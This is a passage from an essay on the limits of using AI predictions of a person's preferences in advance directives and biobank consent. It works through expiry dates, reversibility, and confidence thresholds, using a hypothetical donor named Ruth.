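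The proposals differ in how they handle new questions. A pre-filled directive contains only answers the patient has approved, so nobody needs the model for those questions any more. A P4-assisted living will could also give guidance on situations she never considered. In those situations she has delegated the decision without approving the answer, so the model's accuracy matters again.

By reading either document, she can catch any drift that is already present, but not later changes in herself or the model. Either document also makes it easy for her to adopt the model's answers as her own. People tend to leave pre-selected options alone, and nine of the 75 choices in Singapore changed after participants saw a recommendation. A form she signs without reading would also lack the deliberation that *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* values in advance directives. Reading it properly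 may take her almost as long as filling it in herself.

The form could reduce this problem by leaving the most important boxes blank, showing the prediction only after she has answered, and highlighting any disagreement. The P4 project at NUS Medicine already aims to point out tensions between a person's stated priorities, which would help her find answers she may want to reconsider. A biobank that used pre-filled forms would need donors to actively confirm each answer, because European law doesn't accept a pre-ticked box as consent.

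### Expiry dates and reversal

The rule can set expiry dates for answers, to account for changes in the person. Suppose donors' answers about companies start out reliable and 2% of them go out of date each year. After two and a half years, about 95% are still current, so a biobank with a threshold of 0.95 should ask again. To set real expiry dates, a biobank would have to re-ask a sample of donors, and the dates would differ by subject. In the Singapore workshops, nine of the 15 participants changed at least one of their settings within a single session. Their preferred daily activities stayed fairly stable, while their goals for care and the pain or cost they would accept changed more. One participant said her confidence in the system would depend on how often, how deeply and how recently she had tested it.

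Renewing four answers might take Ruth five minutes every few years. When the base model changes, she would need to check only the predictions that changed.

Being able to undo the model's actions makes its errors less harmful, but no rarer. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions to AI agents, found that practitioners care whether they can undo an action and work out afterwards what happened. If Ruth notices half of the model's errors and can fully undo them, the average harm from an error falls from the equivalent of twenty interruptions to ten, and the threshold for answering falls from 0.95 to 0.9. She can catch any kind of drift this way, but only if she reads the notices, which takes perhaps a minute each.

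A biobank can't recover a blood sample that a laboratory has used up, or data that a company has copied. It could give Ruth a chance to reverse each decision by telling her about it and waiting a month before releasing anything. If she never opens the message, though, the model's answer still isn't her own consent.

### Two requests for Ruth

Suppose Ruth considers it twenty times as bad for the biobank to misuse her sample as to send her a letter. The public hospital and the drug company now ask for the sample. Her past answers fit both "no commercial users" and "only research that treats illness", and these two rules may lead to opposite decisions on the request. Even if other donors' answers raised the probability that she would agree to 0.8, the model should approve the request only if she considered misuse less than five times as bad as a letter. She considers it twenty times as bad,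 so the biobank should write to her.

It should also ask whether she accepts companies as partners in medical research generally. If her reply would help with ten later requests, the burden of asking is only a tenth of a letter per request, so the threshold for skipping the letter rises to 0.995. After she replies, the model might answer the next request for a similar cancer study, if tests on other donors support a high enough p and she has a month to object.

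Ruth's record contains almost nothing relevant to the question about breaking a promise to a dying parent. If 70% of people think it is wrong, the model could predict that she does too, with a p of about 0.7. That would justify answering only if a wrong answer were less than about three times as bad as an interruption, and the prediction would contain no information about Ruth in particular. The model should leave the answer blank. If someone has a good reason to know what she thinks, they should ask her without showing her a guess, and her reply would be the first entry on promises in her record.
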